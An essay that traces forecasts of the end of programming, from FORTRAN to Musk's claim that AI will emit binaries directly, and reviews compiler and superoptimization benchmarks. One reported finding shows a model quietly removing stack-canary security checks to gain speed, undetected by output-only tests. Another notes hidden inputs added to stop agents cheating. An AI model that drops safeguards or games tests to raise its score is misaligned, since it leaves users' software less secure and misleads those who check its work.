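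Some of the scepticism was reasonable. Backus (1981) recalls in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* that the early "automatic programming" systems made computers five or ten times slower. Their promoters advertised "almost human abilities to understand the language and needs of the user", but the systems did clerical work and were hard to use. A-0 and its successors did make hand-copying unnecessary, and programmers put more effort into writing routines that others could reuse.

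John Backus led the IBM team that set out to solve the speed problem. In November 1954, *Specifications for the IBM Mathematical FORmula TRANslating System* (Backus et al., 1954) described FORTRAN, a language in which scientists could write formulas almost as they would on paper. Backus et al. wrote that FORTRAN "should virtually eliminate coding and debugging". "Coding" meant turning a finished plan into machine instructions. They listed "analysis and programming" as a separate step, so they did not expect programmers to disappear.

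Their argument was mainly about money. Of every dollar a customer spent solving a problem, less than 25 cents paid for analysis and programming, and more than 25 cents paid people to code and debug. Machine time for debugging took about another 25 cents, and the final run took the rest. Eliminating coding and debugging would cut the cost by more than half and give the computer almost twice as much time for useful work.

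The predictions for FORTRAN were right about coding. IBM released the compiler in April 1957, and by the autumn of 1958 FORTRAN was producing more than half of the machine instructions for 66 computers, which AI companies today would describe as software writing most of the code.

Backus's team was wrong about debugging, and he later called its forecast "hopelessly optimistic". The team had expected so few mistakes that the first version of the compiler had only weak checks for them. One of the first customers, a Westinghouse laboratory, received the compiler without instructions and had to guess how to run it. The first thing it printed was a message that a comma was missing. The team was also too optimistic about the schedule. In late 1954 it expected to finish the compiler in about six months, and it continued to expect completion within six months for more than two years.

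FORTRAN programmers no longer had to keep track of storage addresses by hand. But FORTRAN also created new work, because many scientists and engineers began to write and debug their own programs, and IBM needed people to maintain the compilers.

### English for managers

A committee of computer makers and users designed COBOL in 1959, drawing heavily on an earlier language of Hopper's. The committee wanted business programs to look like English, partly so that managers could read them. A payroll program might contain the line `MULTIPLY HOURS BY RATE GIVING PAY`.

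Any manager can read that line but may still misunderstand it. COBOL drops fractions of a cent unless the programmer adds the word `ROUNDED`, and nothing in the English suggests this. Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist, warned of such misunderstandings in a short note from the 1960s about compilers that accepted plain English. He wrote that the familiar words would mislead a reader who understands the business but not programming, and that this reader would probably be satisfied once they recognized the problem.

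COBOL did free companies from rewriting all their business software for each new make of computer. But few managers ever read the programs, and COBOL programming became a large profession. Programmers wrote so much COBOL code that banks and governments still employ people to maintain it.

### Software without programmers

By the early 1980s the worry was a shortage of programmers. James Martin, a consultant who had worked at IBM, argued in *Application Development Without Programmers* (1981) that the number of computers was growing much faster than the number of programmers, so users would have to get some of their computing done without programmers. He recommended "fourth-generation" languages, in which a user asks for a result, such as a list of customers who owe more than $1,000, and the software works out the steps.

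Martin was right about many small jobs. *No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986) reports that office workers were by then routinely using spreadsheets and simple databases for tasks that would once have required a custom COBOL program. Those custom programs gave way to a growing software industry, which had to write the spreadsheets and databases, along with the larger systems that fed them data.

In 1981, a small British company released The Last One, a program generator so named because it was supposed to be the last program anyone would need to write. It asked the user questions through menus and then produced a program in BASIC, a language for beginners. It could save someone from typing out a routine record-keeping program, but its output was still source code, and programmers went on writing their own.

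Japan's Fifth Generation project began in 1982 with government funding and a ten-year schedule. Its planners wanted computers that would reason from facts and rules and converse in ordinary language, so that people could state a problem instead of programming a solution. The project trained many researchers and produced working machines, but ordinary processors improved so fast that few customers wanted special ones. It eliminated very little of the need for programming. Similar "expert systems" elsewhere created the new job of interviewing experts and writing down their rules.

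O'Reilly adds later examples. Windows came with drivers for printers and modems, so most programmers no longer had to write them, and the web let people without training build simple sites. Each time old skills lost much of their value, software became cheaper, people wanted more of it, and the number of programmers grew. But O'Reilly also notes that employment begins to fall once customers have as much of a product as they want.

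### Brooks and the nine tenths

Frederick Brooks, who had managed one of IBM's largest software projects, gave the best-known explanation of why programming stays hard. In *No Silver Bullet*, he predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement in software productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade. He divided the difficulty into an essential part, which is working out what the program must do and how its concepts fit together, and an accidental part, which is expressing this in a programming language and fitting it to a machine.

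Brooks then used the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law. Removing all the accidental work would bring a tenfold gain only if that work took up at least nine tenths of the total, and he doubted that it took up nearly that much. He credited high-level languages such as FORTRAN with at least a fivefold gain, which by the same arithmetic means they had already removed at least four fifths of the earlier work. He wrote that "the hard thing about building software is deciding what to say, not saying it." Little of the remaining work was mechanical, so he did not expect AI to change much.

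Coding agents weaken this argument because they help with the essential work as well as the accidental. They propose designs, point out contradictions in a request, and write tests. Building faster also helps clients decide what to build, so the two kinds of work are less separate than the formula implies. Brooks thought that clients could not specify a modern product exactly until they had tried some versions of it, and he considered rapid prototyping one of the most promising ways to attack the essential difficulty. If an agent can build a rough version in an hour, a client can reject five of them in a day.

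Even so, the evidence on finished software has mostly supported Brooks so far. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that large gains in writing code had only partly reached the software that companies release, because people remained a bottleneck. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means one can hardly replace the other. If both inputs start at 1 and carry equal weight in the standard constant-elasticity formula, doubling the AI input raises output by 21 percent, and unlimited AI raises it by only 26 percent.

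A cruder calculation gives a similar answer. The blogger Philipp Dubach puts writing code at 25 to 35 percent of the work over the life of software. By Amdahl's law, if writing code took no time, the work as a whole would go 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast.

Both results come from teams that had only begun to reorganize around agents, and the share of the work that agents can do is still rising. Staff at Anthropic now report a twelvefold gain, above Brooks's tenfold threshold, though METR considers that figure very weak evidence. Brooks's forecast covered the decade after 1986, and it held. Nobody has yet shown a tenfold gain from AI across all of software development, but it no longer seems safe to rule one out.

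### Parnas on a "euphemism"

In 1985 the software engineer David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the US government on the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against nuclear missiles. He wrote a set of short essays explaining why nobody could rely on the shield's software. One dealt with automatic programming, the idea that people write a specification and the computer finds a program. Parnas called the phrase "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language than was then available".

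In the oldest paper he knew on the subject, written in the 1940s, Saul Gorn asked whether automatic programming was feasible and concluded that it was. Gorn's system was what programmers now call an assembler. The programmer typed a short code such as CLA, and the machine punched the right holes in a paper tape.

Parnas also argued that writing a specification that describes the steps to take is programming. If the specification describes only the desired result, the computer will usually produce a program that is far too slow. That fairly described forty years of attempts, except for a few well-understood tasks such as sorting.

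The second half of the dilemma largely no longer applies to agents. People now describe the result they want, and agents deliver programs that run fast enough to use. An agent can time a program, find the slow part and rewrite it, which no earlier program generator could do for software in general. The word "euphemism" also describes agents less well. A request in English is not a higher-level language in Parnas's sense, because no fixed rules determine which program it stands for.

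His remaining objection, that people make mistakes in specifications just as they do in programs, has held up better. An AI agent can detect that two requirements conflict and prompt the user to say which matters more. Detecting a requirement that nobody mentioned, such as a tax rule that only the accounts department knows, is much harder.

### Dijkstra on plain language

Dijkstra was the most hostile of the classic critics. In his 1978 essay *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, he expected computers to fail to understand English and doubted that people would be better off if they succeeded. He wrote that the "naturalness" of our native tongues amounts to the ease with which we can use them to make statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious". Formal symbols obey a few simple rules that automatically exclude many kinds of nonsense.

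He supported this with the history of mathematics, arguing that Greek mathematics stalled because it relied on words and pictures, and that European mathematics advanced rapidly once people like Descartes and Leibniz gave it symbols. He also argued that moving work to the machine does not necessarily reduce the work for people, because communication between them takes effort too.

Dijkstra pictured a machine that carries out any instruction, however foolish. A coding agent can ask what the user meant, run the program, show the result and revise the program if the user complains. The first request therefore doesn't have to be precise. This works well for a web page, where mistakes are visible, but badly for a payroll program that drops fractions of a cent, because the user may never notice the error.

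He also guessed that machines programmed in our native languages would be as "damned difficult to make as they would be to use". They were difficult to make, but millions of people now use them without much trouble.

He still looks right about the value of formal notation. Agents now write the formal text instead of users, turning vague English into code that a compiler can check. In the extreme case of the Riemann proof, volunteers quickly confirmed the Lean version, but nobody has read the version in ordinary language.

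Some of the care that Dijkstra demanded has returned in the files of standing instructions that many programmers now write for their agents. In *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages*, Nesbitt (2026) examined 5,682 software projects that many others depend on and found such files in 353 of them, about 6 percent. Almost none had one in March 2025.

### Welsh and Huang

The modern forecasts began soon after language models could write short programs. In January 2023, Matt Welsh, a former Harvard computer science professor who had started an AI company, wrote in *The End of Programming* that "the conventional idea of 'writing a program' is headed for extinction". He expected trained AI systems to replace most software, and AI to generate the simple programs that people would still need.

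Welsh gave no date. His prediction about generated programs is coming true faster than most programmers expected, for complicated programs as well as simple ones. His larger prediction was that AI systems would replace conventional software, but so far they are producing more of it than people ever did, because a conventional program is cheap to run and does the same thing every time.

In February 2024 Jensen Huang of Nvidia told a conference in Dubai that the usual advice to teach every child to program was almost exactly wrong. "It is our job to create computing technology such that nobody has to program," he said, adding that the programming language would be human. He suggested that young people study fields like biology, farming or manufacturing instead.

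Huang described a goal without setting a deadline. People without training can now get a working program by asking for it, so the goal is close for small projects. On large ones, professionals still decide how the parts fit together and whether the result is safe to use. His statement was hard to test as career advice, because a student who followed it in 2024 would now be only partway through a degree. Learning to program also teaches people to state a problem exactly, which is still useful when an agent writes the code.

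### "90 percent of the code"

In an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations on 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic spoke of a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months", which meant by September 2025. He added that AI might be writing "essentially all of the code" within twelve months, or by March 2026.

News reports often left out his next point, that programmers would still have to specify an app's purpose, make the overall design decisions, make the code work with other people's and judge whether it was secure. He expected human productivity to rise while such tasks remained, but he thought AI would eventually take them over too.

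He did not say whose code he meant, and the answer depends heavily on that.

| Whose code | What the figure counts | Share from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Merged code | More than 80% in May 2026 |
| Google | New code | 50% in autumn 2025, 75% in April 2026 |
| More than 400 companies | Developers' own estimates | 51.9% in the second quarter of 2026 |
| 1,149 professionals | Code that AI wrote or "significantly assisted" | 42% in 2025 |
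| Widely used open-source packages | Changes that openly declare AI use | 0.5% in August 2025, 5.3% in July 2026 |

The row for 400 companies comes from DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026). DX, which measures developers' productivity, had reported 27.4 percent for the first quarter. The steep rise in three months may partly reflect how people answer. DX reads the answers as the share of work that developers hand to AI, not a literal count of lines. The 42 percent covers a looser category than Amodei's and comes from a survey by the software company Sonar, which EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) describes.

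The open-source figure is a minimum because Nesbitt counted only changes with an explicit marker, such as a line naming Claude as co-author, and many people leave none. Ten projects accounted for 41 percent of the marked changes over the year, and most active projects had none. Other measures suggest agents are much more widespread. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites an estimate that 22 to 29 percent of the projects in a sample of more than 120,000 had adopted coding agents by February 2026. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found that adoption among projects started after August 2025 was more than twice as high as in the same team's earlier sample.

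Both halves of the forecast were wrong about the software industry. Google was at about 50 percent around the first deadline, and the average company in DX's data was far below "essentially all" at the second. Amodei disagrees, at least in part. In early 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the 90 percent had happened "at least at some places", including Anthropic, according to Patel's transcript, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. That is true on a looser count that includes scripts and experiments, but Claude's measured share of merged code was a little over 80 percent eight months after the deadline.

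Still, Claude's share of the code at Anthropic had been in the low single digits only weeks before Amodei spoke. Anyone who had predicted in March 2025 that it would rise only to 10 or 20 percent would have been much further off than he was. Todd found that company leaders tend to be right about the direction of change but early by up to a year, and Amodei's error fits that pattern.

The percentage of code that AI writes is also losing its value as a measure. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called it "meaningless" in October 2026 because AI now influences every piece of code the company touches, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. He prefers to count results. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* reports that in the four weeks after engineers got Google's Argon model, they submitted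 30 percent more changes and had to reverse a third fewer. If he meant the number of reversals rather than the rate, the share of changes reversed fell by almost half. That would be an impressive gain in quality, but four weeks is a short time to discover bugs.

### From lines of code to jobs

Amodei told Patel that people had misheard his forecast as a claim that companies would need 90 percent fewer engineers. He described separate thresholds, in which AI first writes 90 percent of the lines of code, then all of them, then does 90 percent of an engineer's whole job, including testing and design documents, and then all of today's tasks. He expects demand for engineers to fall by 90 percent only after that, and he gave no date. Patel pointed out that compilers already write all the machine code, so the number of lines is a poor measure of productivity. FORTRAN had passed the 50 percent mark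 in 1958, and the profession grew enormously afterwards.

American job figures fit Brooks's division of the work fairly well. In 2024 the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 120,000 "computer programmers", who mostly turn other people's designs into code, and about 1.7 million "software developers", who also do the designing. It expected programmer jobs to decline over the next decade and developer jobs to grow. Some of the difference comes from changes in job titles, but programmer jobs have been declining since long before language models.

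Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford found in payroll records that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20 percent between late 2022 and July 2025, while older developers kept their jobs. AI may well have contributed, since beginners do more of the routine coding. But most of the fall came before coding agents were common, and companies were also cutting back after a hiring boom during the pandemic. The finding weakly supports Huang's advice but is not yet evidence of a 90 percent drop in demand.

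O'Reilly expects cheaper software to create more work again, but Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in the number of new apps on four large marketplaces without an increase in overall app use. This suggests that writing more programs will not always lead to more use. It does not show that demand has run out, because most professional software never appears on an app store.

When earlier tools automated part of programming, as compilers did with machine instructions, no machine could do the remaining design work, so companies had to hire people for it. That may change, because agents are improving at design too. If they become good enough, the first sign in the job figures would probably be falling employment among experienced developers, which had not happened by mid-2025.

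## Musk's prediction that AI will write binaries directly by the end of 2026

Most earlier tools that people expected to end programming were compilers or produced source code. Musk goes further by predicting that both source code and compilers will disappear.

Musk made the prediction on 11 February 2026 at an xAI staff meeting that he published on X, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). A colleague had just suggested that engineers who write compilers should ask themselves whether the work was still worthwhile. Musk then said that "maybe even by the end of this year", "you don't even bother doing coding, the AI just creates the binary directly". In the transcript, *Elon Musk Reveals xAI's Insane Supercluster & SpaceX Moon Mission Secrets* (2026), he also says that AI can create a much more efficient binary than any compiler can. He said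 people would ask for an optimized binary that achieves a particular outcome, and would "probably" no longer need the intermediate step of coding by the end of the year.

Musk's prediction combines three claims, each of which could be true without the next: AI can produce a binary without source code, the binary is better than a compiler's, and people therefore stop using source code.

Musk has also written on X that "code itself will go away". He endorsed a post that called generating binaries with AI "the most energy-efficient approach to computing", according to engrlog. The investor Marc Andreessen has raised a similar possibility as a question, without making a forecast.

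### Old words as fresh news

News sites, including Mondo in *Programiranje kakvo poznajemo nestaje do kraja 2026?*, covered the remark within days, in February. Four months later, outlets reported the same words again. 24/7 Wall St. (2026) did so on 8 June, and NDTV's *Why Elon Musk Says This Once Top Job May Be Dead* reported that Musk had "now" said them, at an unnamed conference. In July, the Moscow radio station Говорит Москва repeated them in *Илон Маск предсказал смерть программирования к концу этого года*. Orth's *Elon Musk*, published on a German finance site, also repeated them that month, but did mention the xAI staff meeting.

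The repetition makes the forecast look bolder than it was, because "the end of this year" was more than ten months away in February but only five in July. It also makes the forecast look better supported. A reader who saw the headlines in both months might think Musk had renewed his prediction after looking at the latest progress, when these articles were all quoting one remark.

Some versions also restated Musk's prediction for the end of the year as something that had already happened. *Intention Becomes Execution* (Huffman, 2026) reproduces a 10 July post in which an X user wrote that AI "no longer needs programming languages at all" and already writes machine code directly.

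### Four weeks before the deadline

As of 5 December 2026, no company appears to have released a product that turns a request into a binary without producing source code first, including SpaceX, which xAI is now part of. Unless something very surprising happens this month, the prediction that people will stop using source code by the end of the year will be wrong.

SpaceX has invested heavily in tools for working with source code. In August it completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, which makes an editor for writing programs with AI. The editor is now called Grok Build, according to Ehsan (2026) in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*. It still includes the usual tools for working on source code, and the company also offers Grok Origin, where agents can store code, according to HeadTopics' *SpaceXのAIコーディング製品統合、Grok BuildとしてCursorを再編*. SpaceX may just be selling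 what customers want today, but it is odd to launch such products if you expect source code to be obsolete within a month.

The coding tools themselves are written in ordinary source code. In July, the programmer Simon Willison looked through xAI's own terminal-based coding agent and found files of Rust. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI's competing agent, Codex, has 950,933 lines of Rust.

When Musk made the forecast about binaries, he also said he expected xAI's coding model to be state of the art in two to three months, or by about mid-May. In August he told Cursor's staff that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*.

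Musk specifically said that AI would skip writing code, which is a stronger claim than that people will stop typing it. A generous reading credits him with only the weaker claim and finds him right for some users, since someone who asks an agent for a small app today may get a working program without ever seeing any code.

### Four bytes

A very small program is enough to show what the step does. This function in C adds two whole numbers:

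`int add(int a, int b) { return a + b; }`

On an ordinary Linux PC, a compiler can turn a function that adds two integers into four bytes, 8D 04 37 C3. The first byte selects an instruction that was originally used to calculate memory addresses but is also a quick way to add. The second byte gives the register (one of the processor's storage slots) for the result, and the third gives the two registers to add. The last byte returns to the code that called the function.

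Other machines need different bytes:

| Machine | Bytes for the same function |
|---|---|
| x86-64 processor, Linux | 8D 04 37 C3 |
| x86-64 processor, Windows | 8D 04 11 C3 |
| 64-bit Arm processor, Linux | 00 00 01 0B C0 03 5F D6 |

The first two rows are for the same processor but differ because Linux and Windows have different conventions about which registers hold a function's inputs. If a model emitted the Linux bytes in a Windows program, the program would add whatever numbers were in the wrong two registers, and it might not crash.

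Smaller mistakes are possible too. Changing 37 to 77 flips a single bit and makes the function return a + 2b. It still gives the right answer whenever b is zero, but given 2 and 3, it returns 8.

A compiler's rules are supposed to produce instructions that give the correct sum for every pair of inputs for which C defines one. The compiler applies those rules the same way each time, and the same line of C works for all three rows of the table. Compilers do have bugs, and in 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues reported finding more than 325 of them by feeding compilers random programs. But developers can fix a compiler bug once for everyone who uses that compiler, whereas a model that writes each binary afresh can make a new mistake each time.

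A real binary also contains much more than a function. The file needs headers that specify where the operating system should load it and start running it, and it has to link to the system's libraries. A model writing the file directly would have to get all of this right for every machine the program is meant to run on.

Now suppose someone wants to subtract instead of add. In C, this means replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, and a reviewer can see the change at a glance. On Linux, the bytes become 89 F8 29 F0 C3. There are now five, and only the last is unchanged. If the extra byte shifts later code, every jump across that point needs a new distance. Compilers and linkers (programs that join compiled pieces) recalculate these distances automatically. Without them, the model would have to do it, or rewrite the whole file and risk changing something that worked.

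Musk himself has relied on source code for review. FOSS Force (2026) reported that in July he promised to publish X's entire codebase and invite outsiders to confirm that it matched what was running. If X existed only as a binary, he could still publish it, but hardly anyone could read it.

### What compilers miss

The case for Musk's idea starts with the fact that compilers don't guarantee the fastest possible code. A compiler applies general rules that have to be safe for every program, and it has to finish quickly. Searching for a faster program that does the same thing is called superoptimization. Until recently, it worked only on tiny pieces of code, usually up to 15 instructions without loops.

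Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *SuperCoder*, tried it with language models on much longer programs. They took 8,072 C programs from programming competitions and compiled each with GCC, a standard compiler, at its highest general optimization level (-O3), which produced an average of 130 lines of assembly. They gave a model the C program and GCC's assembly and asked for faster assembly. If the new version failed a test or ran slower, they kept GCC's and counted the speedup as 1.

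The researchers tried 23 existing models, then trained a small one, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, on 7,872 of the programs to create SuperCoder. The training reward was zero for assembly that failed any test and otherwise equal to the speedup. The results below are for 200 programs kept out of the training.

| Model | Programs that passed every test | Average speedup over GCC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.0% | 1.13 times |
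| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.0% | 1.30 times |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51.5% | 1.43 times |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, before training | 61.4% | 1.10 times |
| SuperCoder | 95.0% | 1.46 times |

The pass rate is less impressive than it looks, because a model that copied GCC's assembly unchanged would pass every time. Speeding up the code is harder. The average speedup of 1.46 times means that a typical program took about a third less time than the version GCC had already optimized. When SuperCoder made eight attempts at each program and Wei and colleagues kept the best, the average rose to 1.93 times.

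Failures count as a speedup of 1, so the successful programs work out to an average of about 1.8 times GCC's speed for Claude Opus 4 and about 1.5 times for SuperCoder. Training seems to have improved the small model's reliability more than it encouraged aggressive optimization.

In one example, the C program counts how many bits of a number are 1 by checking them one at a time in a loop. GCC also produced a loop. Claude Opus 4 replaced it with `popcnt`, a single instruction that does the whole job. This is a clever improvement, but part of the gain came from giving up portability. By default, GCC produces code that runs on every 64-bit x86 processor, and the earliest ones don't have `popcnt`. Programmers who don't need to support those processors can set an option that lets GCC use the instruction.

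Other gains came from giving up safety. Compilers often add a "stack canary", a secret value that a function checks before it returns, so that the program stops if an attacker has overwritten nearby memory. Claude Opus 4 had removed such checks in about a quarter of the altered programs that passed their tests. The tests didn't detect this because they only compared outputs. Here too, the programmer could have turned the checks off with a compiler option.

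### Improving the compiler's work is different from replacing it

SuperCoder still needs a compiler. GCC translates the source code into assembly, the model edits the assembly, and an assembler converts it into machine code. GCC's -O3 setting also made these programs 2.65 times as fast as they were without optimization, a bigger gain than any of the models added.

Wei and colleagues also tried giving the models only the C program, without GCC's assembly. SuperCoder then produced no code that would assemble. That was perhaps to be expected, since its training had always included GCC's version, but the Claude models also got much worse. Wei and colleagues conclude that language models could build on a compiler's output but not replace the compiler.

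Even the 95 percent figure means only that the programs passed their tests, about nine for each program. The tests ran 96.2 percent of the lines, which is thorough by ordinary standards, and 87.3 percent of the branches, the alternative paths a program can take. About one in eight branches was therefore never tested. A line that works for one input may also fail for others. For example, a test with b equal to zero runs the only line of the altered `add` function above, but doesn't check it for any other value of b.

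Testing every possible input isn't feasible. Two 32-bit inputs have 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of values, and a computer that checked a billion pairs a second would need about 585 years. A proof would avoid this problem, but no method can decide for every pair of programs whether they always behave the same. Proofs exist for particular programs, but when Wei and colleagues did this work, the available checkers could not handle the loops and branches in the team's assembly code.

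### When models did the whole translation

*Exploring the Feasibility of End-to-End Large Language Model as a Compiler* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to what Musk described. Its benchmark, CompilerEval, has 20 kernels, which are short pieces of code that do heavy calculations such as multiplying matrices, rotating an image or filtering sound. The models received the C code for each kernel and had to write the assembly without seeing a compiler's version.

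Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four main models, succeeded 27.85 percent of the time for x86 processors, 32.30 percent for RISC-V and 35.02 percent for Arm. The researchers think it did better on RISC-V and Arm because their instructions are simpler. Adding advice about common mistakes to the prompt raised Claude's success rate by 7.5 percentage points. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, beat GPT-4o by 5 points.

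The errors of all four models fell into nine types:

| Error | Count | When it showed up |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty instruction | 7,269 | Before running |
| Same name defined twice | 2,556 | Before running |
| Unrecognized character | 2,135 | Before running |
| Register used wrongly | 2,052 | Before running |
| Invalid expression where a fixed number belongs | 1,880 | Before running |
| Forbidden memory access | 1,156 | While running |
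| Wrong result | 622 | While running |
| Instruction the processor can't run | 438 | While running |
| Reference to something that doesn't exist | 267 | Before running |

About 88 percent of the errors stopped the code from running. These are the least worrying kind because the tools report them and an agent can read the message and try again, although the models in this study got only one attempt. Wrong results made up only about 3 percent of the errors, but someone has to know the right answer to notice them.

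These scores come from 2024 models, which were much weaker than today's at every kind of programming. A current agent would very probably do far better on the same 20 kernels. The task was easier than Musk's because the models started from finished C code and never had to decide what the program should do, but it was harder because they could not test their work.

### What models were doing in 2026

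*The New Compiler Stack* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, January 2026) reviews 159 studies that used language models for compilation and related work. It describes direct translation by a model as still preliminary, and hybrids of models and conventional compilers as the most promising path. In some of the studies, the model only chooses among a compiler's existing settings, so it can't break the program. In others, it rewrites the code, so something else has to check the result.

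Later work has moved to lower-level code, mostly for graphics processors (GPUs), where a small gain can be worth a lot of money. The closest to Musk's idea is probably *AsmEvo* (2026), a system in which agents edit compiled code for AMD's GPUs when the source code isn't available. It recovers readable assembly from the compiled file, lets the agents propose changes, and rebuilds the file so that other software can still use it. It then compares the new version's output with the original's before timing it. So agents can now improve a binary without its source, but they start with one that a compiler made, and the system relies on that original to check whether the new version's output is correct.

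Researchers have made programs run faster on NVIDIA's GPUs by reordering the machine instructions after the compiler has finished. Doing more of this is difficult because NVIDIA publishes a tool that turns machine code into readable assembly, but none that turns it back for its recent data-centre chips. *Learning Exact NVIDIA SASS Encoders with 𝔽₂ Linear Algebra* (2026) presents F2Asm, an assembler that encodes instructions by exact rules. An AI agent can then choose the instructions and leave the encoding to F2Asm, which suggests that even people who want AI to work at the lowest level would rather not have it write the bytes. *PTXBench* (2026) tests models one layer higher, on PTX, an assembly-like language that NVIDIA's software translates into machine code.

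No well-known benchmark seems to test whether a model can produce a complete binary from a request in English, so nobody can say how well the best 2026 models would do it. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) provides a hint. It tested agents on deliberately awkward languages such as Brainfuck, which has eight commands and makes the programmer track every memory cell, much as machine code does. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-byte Brainfuck program directly, and it failed. The agent then wrote a Python program to generate the Brainfuck, and the 24,500-byte result passed all six hidden tests.

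The strongest agents often did this without being told to, and their scores fell most on the low-level languages when the researchers took the option away. In Python, an agent can name a memory cell and reuse working logic. In effect, the agents built small compilers to handle low-level languages. An agent with a computer might well do the same if it had to produce a binary without GCC.

### Able to do it, and better off doing it

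Even if next year's models can write any binary correctly, writing binaries directly would still have to be better than writing source code and running a free compiler, which usually takes seconds.

The length of binaries is a disadvantage because companies usually charge for models by the token, a short chunk of text. *CLARC* (2026), a benchmark for code search, found that one group of short C and C++ functions averaged 119 tokens as source code and 754 as assembly, while a group of longer ones averaged 707 and 2,273. A model writing assembly would therefore have to write about three to six times as much text, and read it again whenever it needed to change something. Raw bytes could take even more tokens. At one byte per token and 100 tokens a second, a program of 10 million bytes would take about 28 hours to write.

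Longer output also gives a model more chances to make a mistake. If a model made one random mistake in every 100,000 tokens, it would write a 10,000-token source program without mistakes about 90 percent of the time, but a million-token binary only about once in 22,000 attempts. This exaggerates the difference, because real mistakes aren't random and agents test and repair their work. But repairs also cost money, and using a compiler makes most of them unnecessary.

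engrlog's critique rests on a similar point. In a summary that Menéame's *Por qué «saltarse el código y dar directamente el binario»* reproduces, the author describes a compiler as an "idea to binary" machine that already exists, with a specification and fixed rules, so that the same input gives the same output. This is a good argument for keeping compilers, but it overstates what they do. A compiler can't start from an idea. Someone has to turn the idea into a program first, and agents are now very good at that. An agent with a compiler comes quite close to the machine that Musk described, except that it leaves source code behind.

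Musk also claimed that AI's binaries would be more efficient. How much energy they would save depends on how often a program runs, because the model does its work once and the savings come with every run. If a company spends $10 million a year running one piece of GPU code, a version that is 5 percent faster saves about $480,000 a year, which would pay for a great deal of AI. A phone app that spends most of its time waiting for input would save almost nothing. So it makes sense to hand-tune the machine code of a few heavily used functions, as expert programmers have long done, and leave the rest to the compiler.

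Even for those functions, a model can often gain the missing speed by rewriting the source code. *Pattern-Driven Evaluation of LLM Code Optimization* (2026) collects programs that stay slow after GCC has optimized them as much as it can, each with a faster version written by hand. A model has to produce the faster program as source code, which GCC then compiles. *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 722 kernels, with hidden inputs to stop them from cheating. The agents' programs ran up to five times as fast as those from tools that automatically spread a program's work over many processor cores. When the researchers moved the programs to another machine, 93 to 99 percent of those without device-specific code still gave correct answers, whereas a binary tuned for one chip might not work on another.

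Agents can also add missing optimizations to compilers. In *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?*, Xu and Zhou (2026) built a benchmark from 40 cases in which developers had added a missing optimization to LLVM, the system behind many modern compilers. Agents have to write the same kind of patch, which is still hard for them. But a rule that an agent adds to LLVM speeds up every program that can use it, and a human expert has to review it only once. If models are better than compilers at finding optimizations, adding those optimizations to the compiler seems more efficient than rewriting one binary at a time.

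Even for embedded devices, where memory is scarce and speed matters, researchers have models write source code. *InCoder-32B* (2026) includes 500 tasks for small microcontrollers with strict time limits. The model writes C, and GCC compiles it.

### Could proof replace reading?

Programmers' main objection to Musk has been about control. When he spoke of getting rid of source code, many replied that people would no longer know how their programs work and would be unable to control the AI that wrote them, according to GRYOnline.pl's *„Pozbyć się kodu źródłowego" to według Elona Muska kolejny krok AI*. One answer is that AI could explain any binary on request, which would help, but the reader would have to trust the explanation. An explanation exact enough to check against the binary would be very much like source code.

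Computer-checked proof is a better answer, and it has become more realistic this year. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) uses language models and Lean, the language of the Riemann proof, to check whether a compiler's translation is faithful. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) combines agents with verification to optimize real programs. If a model could attach such a proof to each binary, nobody would need to worry that the model had flipped a bit or that the tests had missed a branch.

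But a proof needs a precise statement of what it is meant to prove. The volunteers who checked the Riemann proof could compare it with a precise statement of the hypothesis. For most software, the source code is the only precise statement of what the program should do. Without it, people would need to write a formal specification, or have an AI write one and then read it carefully. The specification might be shorter and easier to follow than a program, but it would still be written in a language with exact rules.

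Musk has since made a broader forecast. On 31 August he wrote that by the end of 2027 AI would be superhuman at anything digital that doesn't involve moving atoms (Raj, 2026, *AI will reach superhuman ability across digital tasks by 2027*). That would include writing better machine code than any compiler. The forecast could come true without source code disappearing, because an AI that could write perfect binaries by itself would still save time and money by using a compiler for most of them.

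## Whether coding agents still need programming languages

If AI is making programming languages obsolete, which language an agent uses should matter less and less. Acher and Jézéquel (2026) tested this at the University of Rennes. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* opens with Musk's remark that code will go away and treats it as a testable claim. Between February and April 2026, Acher had two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, build 34 chess engines in 17 languages.

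### Thirty-four chess engines

Chess suits the purpose because its rules are the same in every language and the agent can check exactly whether a program follows them. The program counts every sequence of legal moves up to a given length, and the agent compares the total with published figures.

Acher told the agents which language to use and that he wanted a high rating. He then installed missing tools, passed on error messages and asked for improvements, but let the agents choose every algorithm. The languages included Java, Python, COBOL, Brainfuck and the typesetting language TeX.

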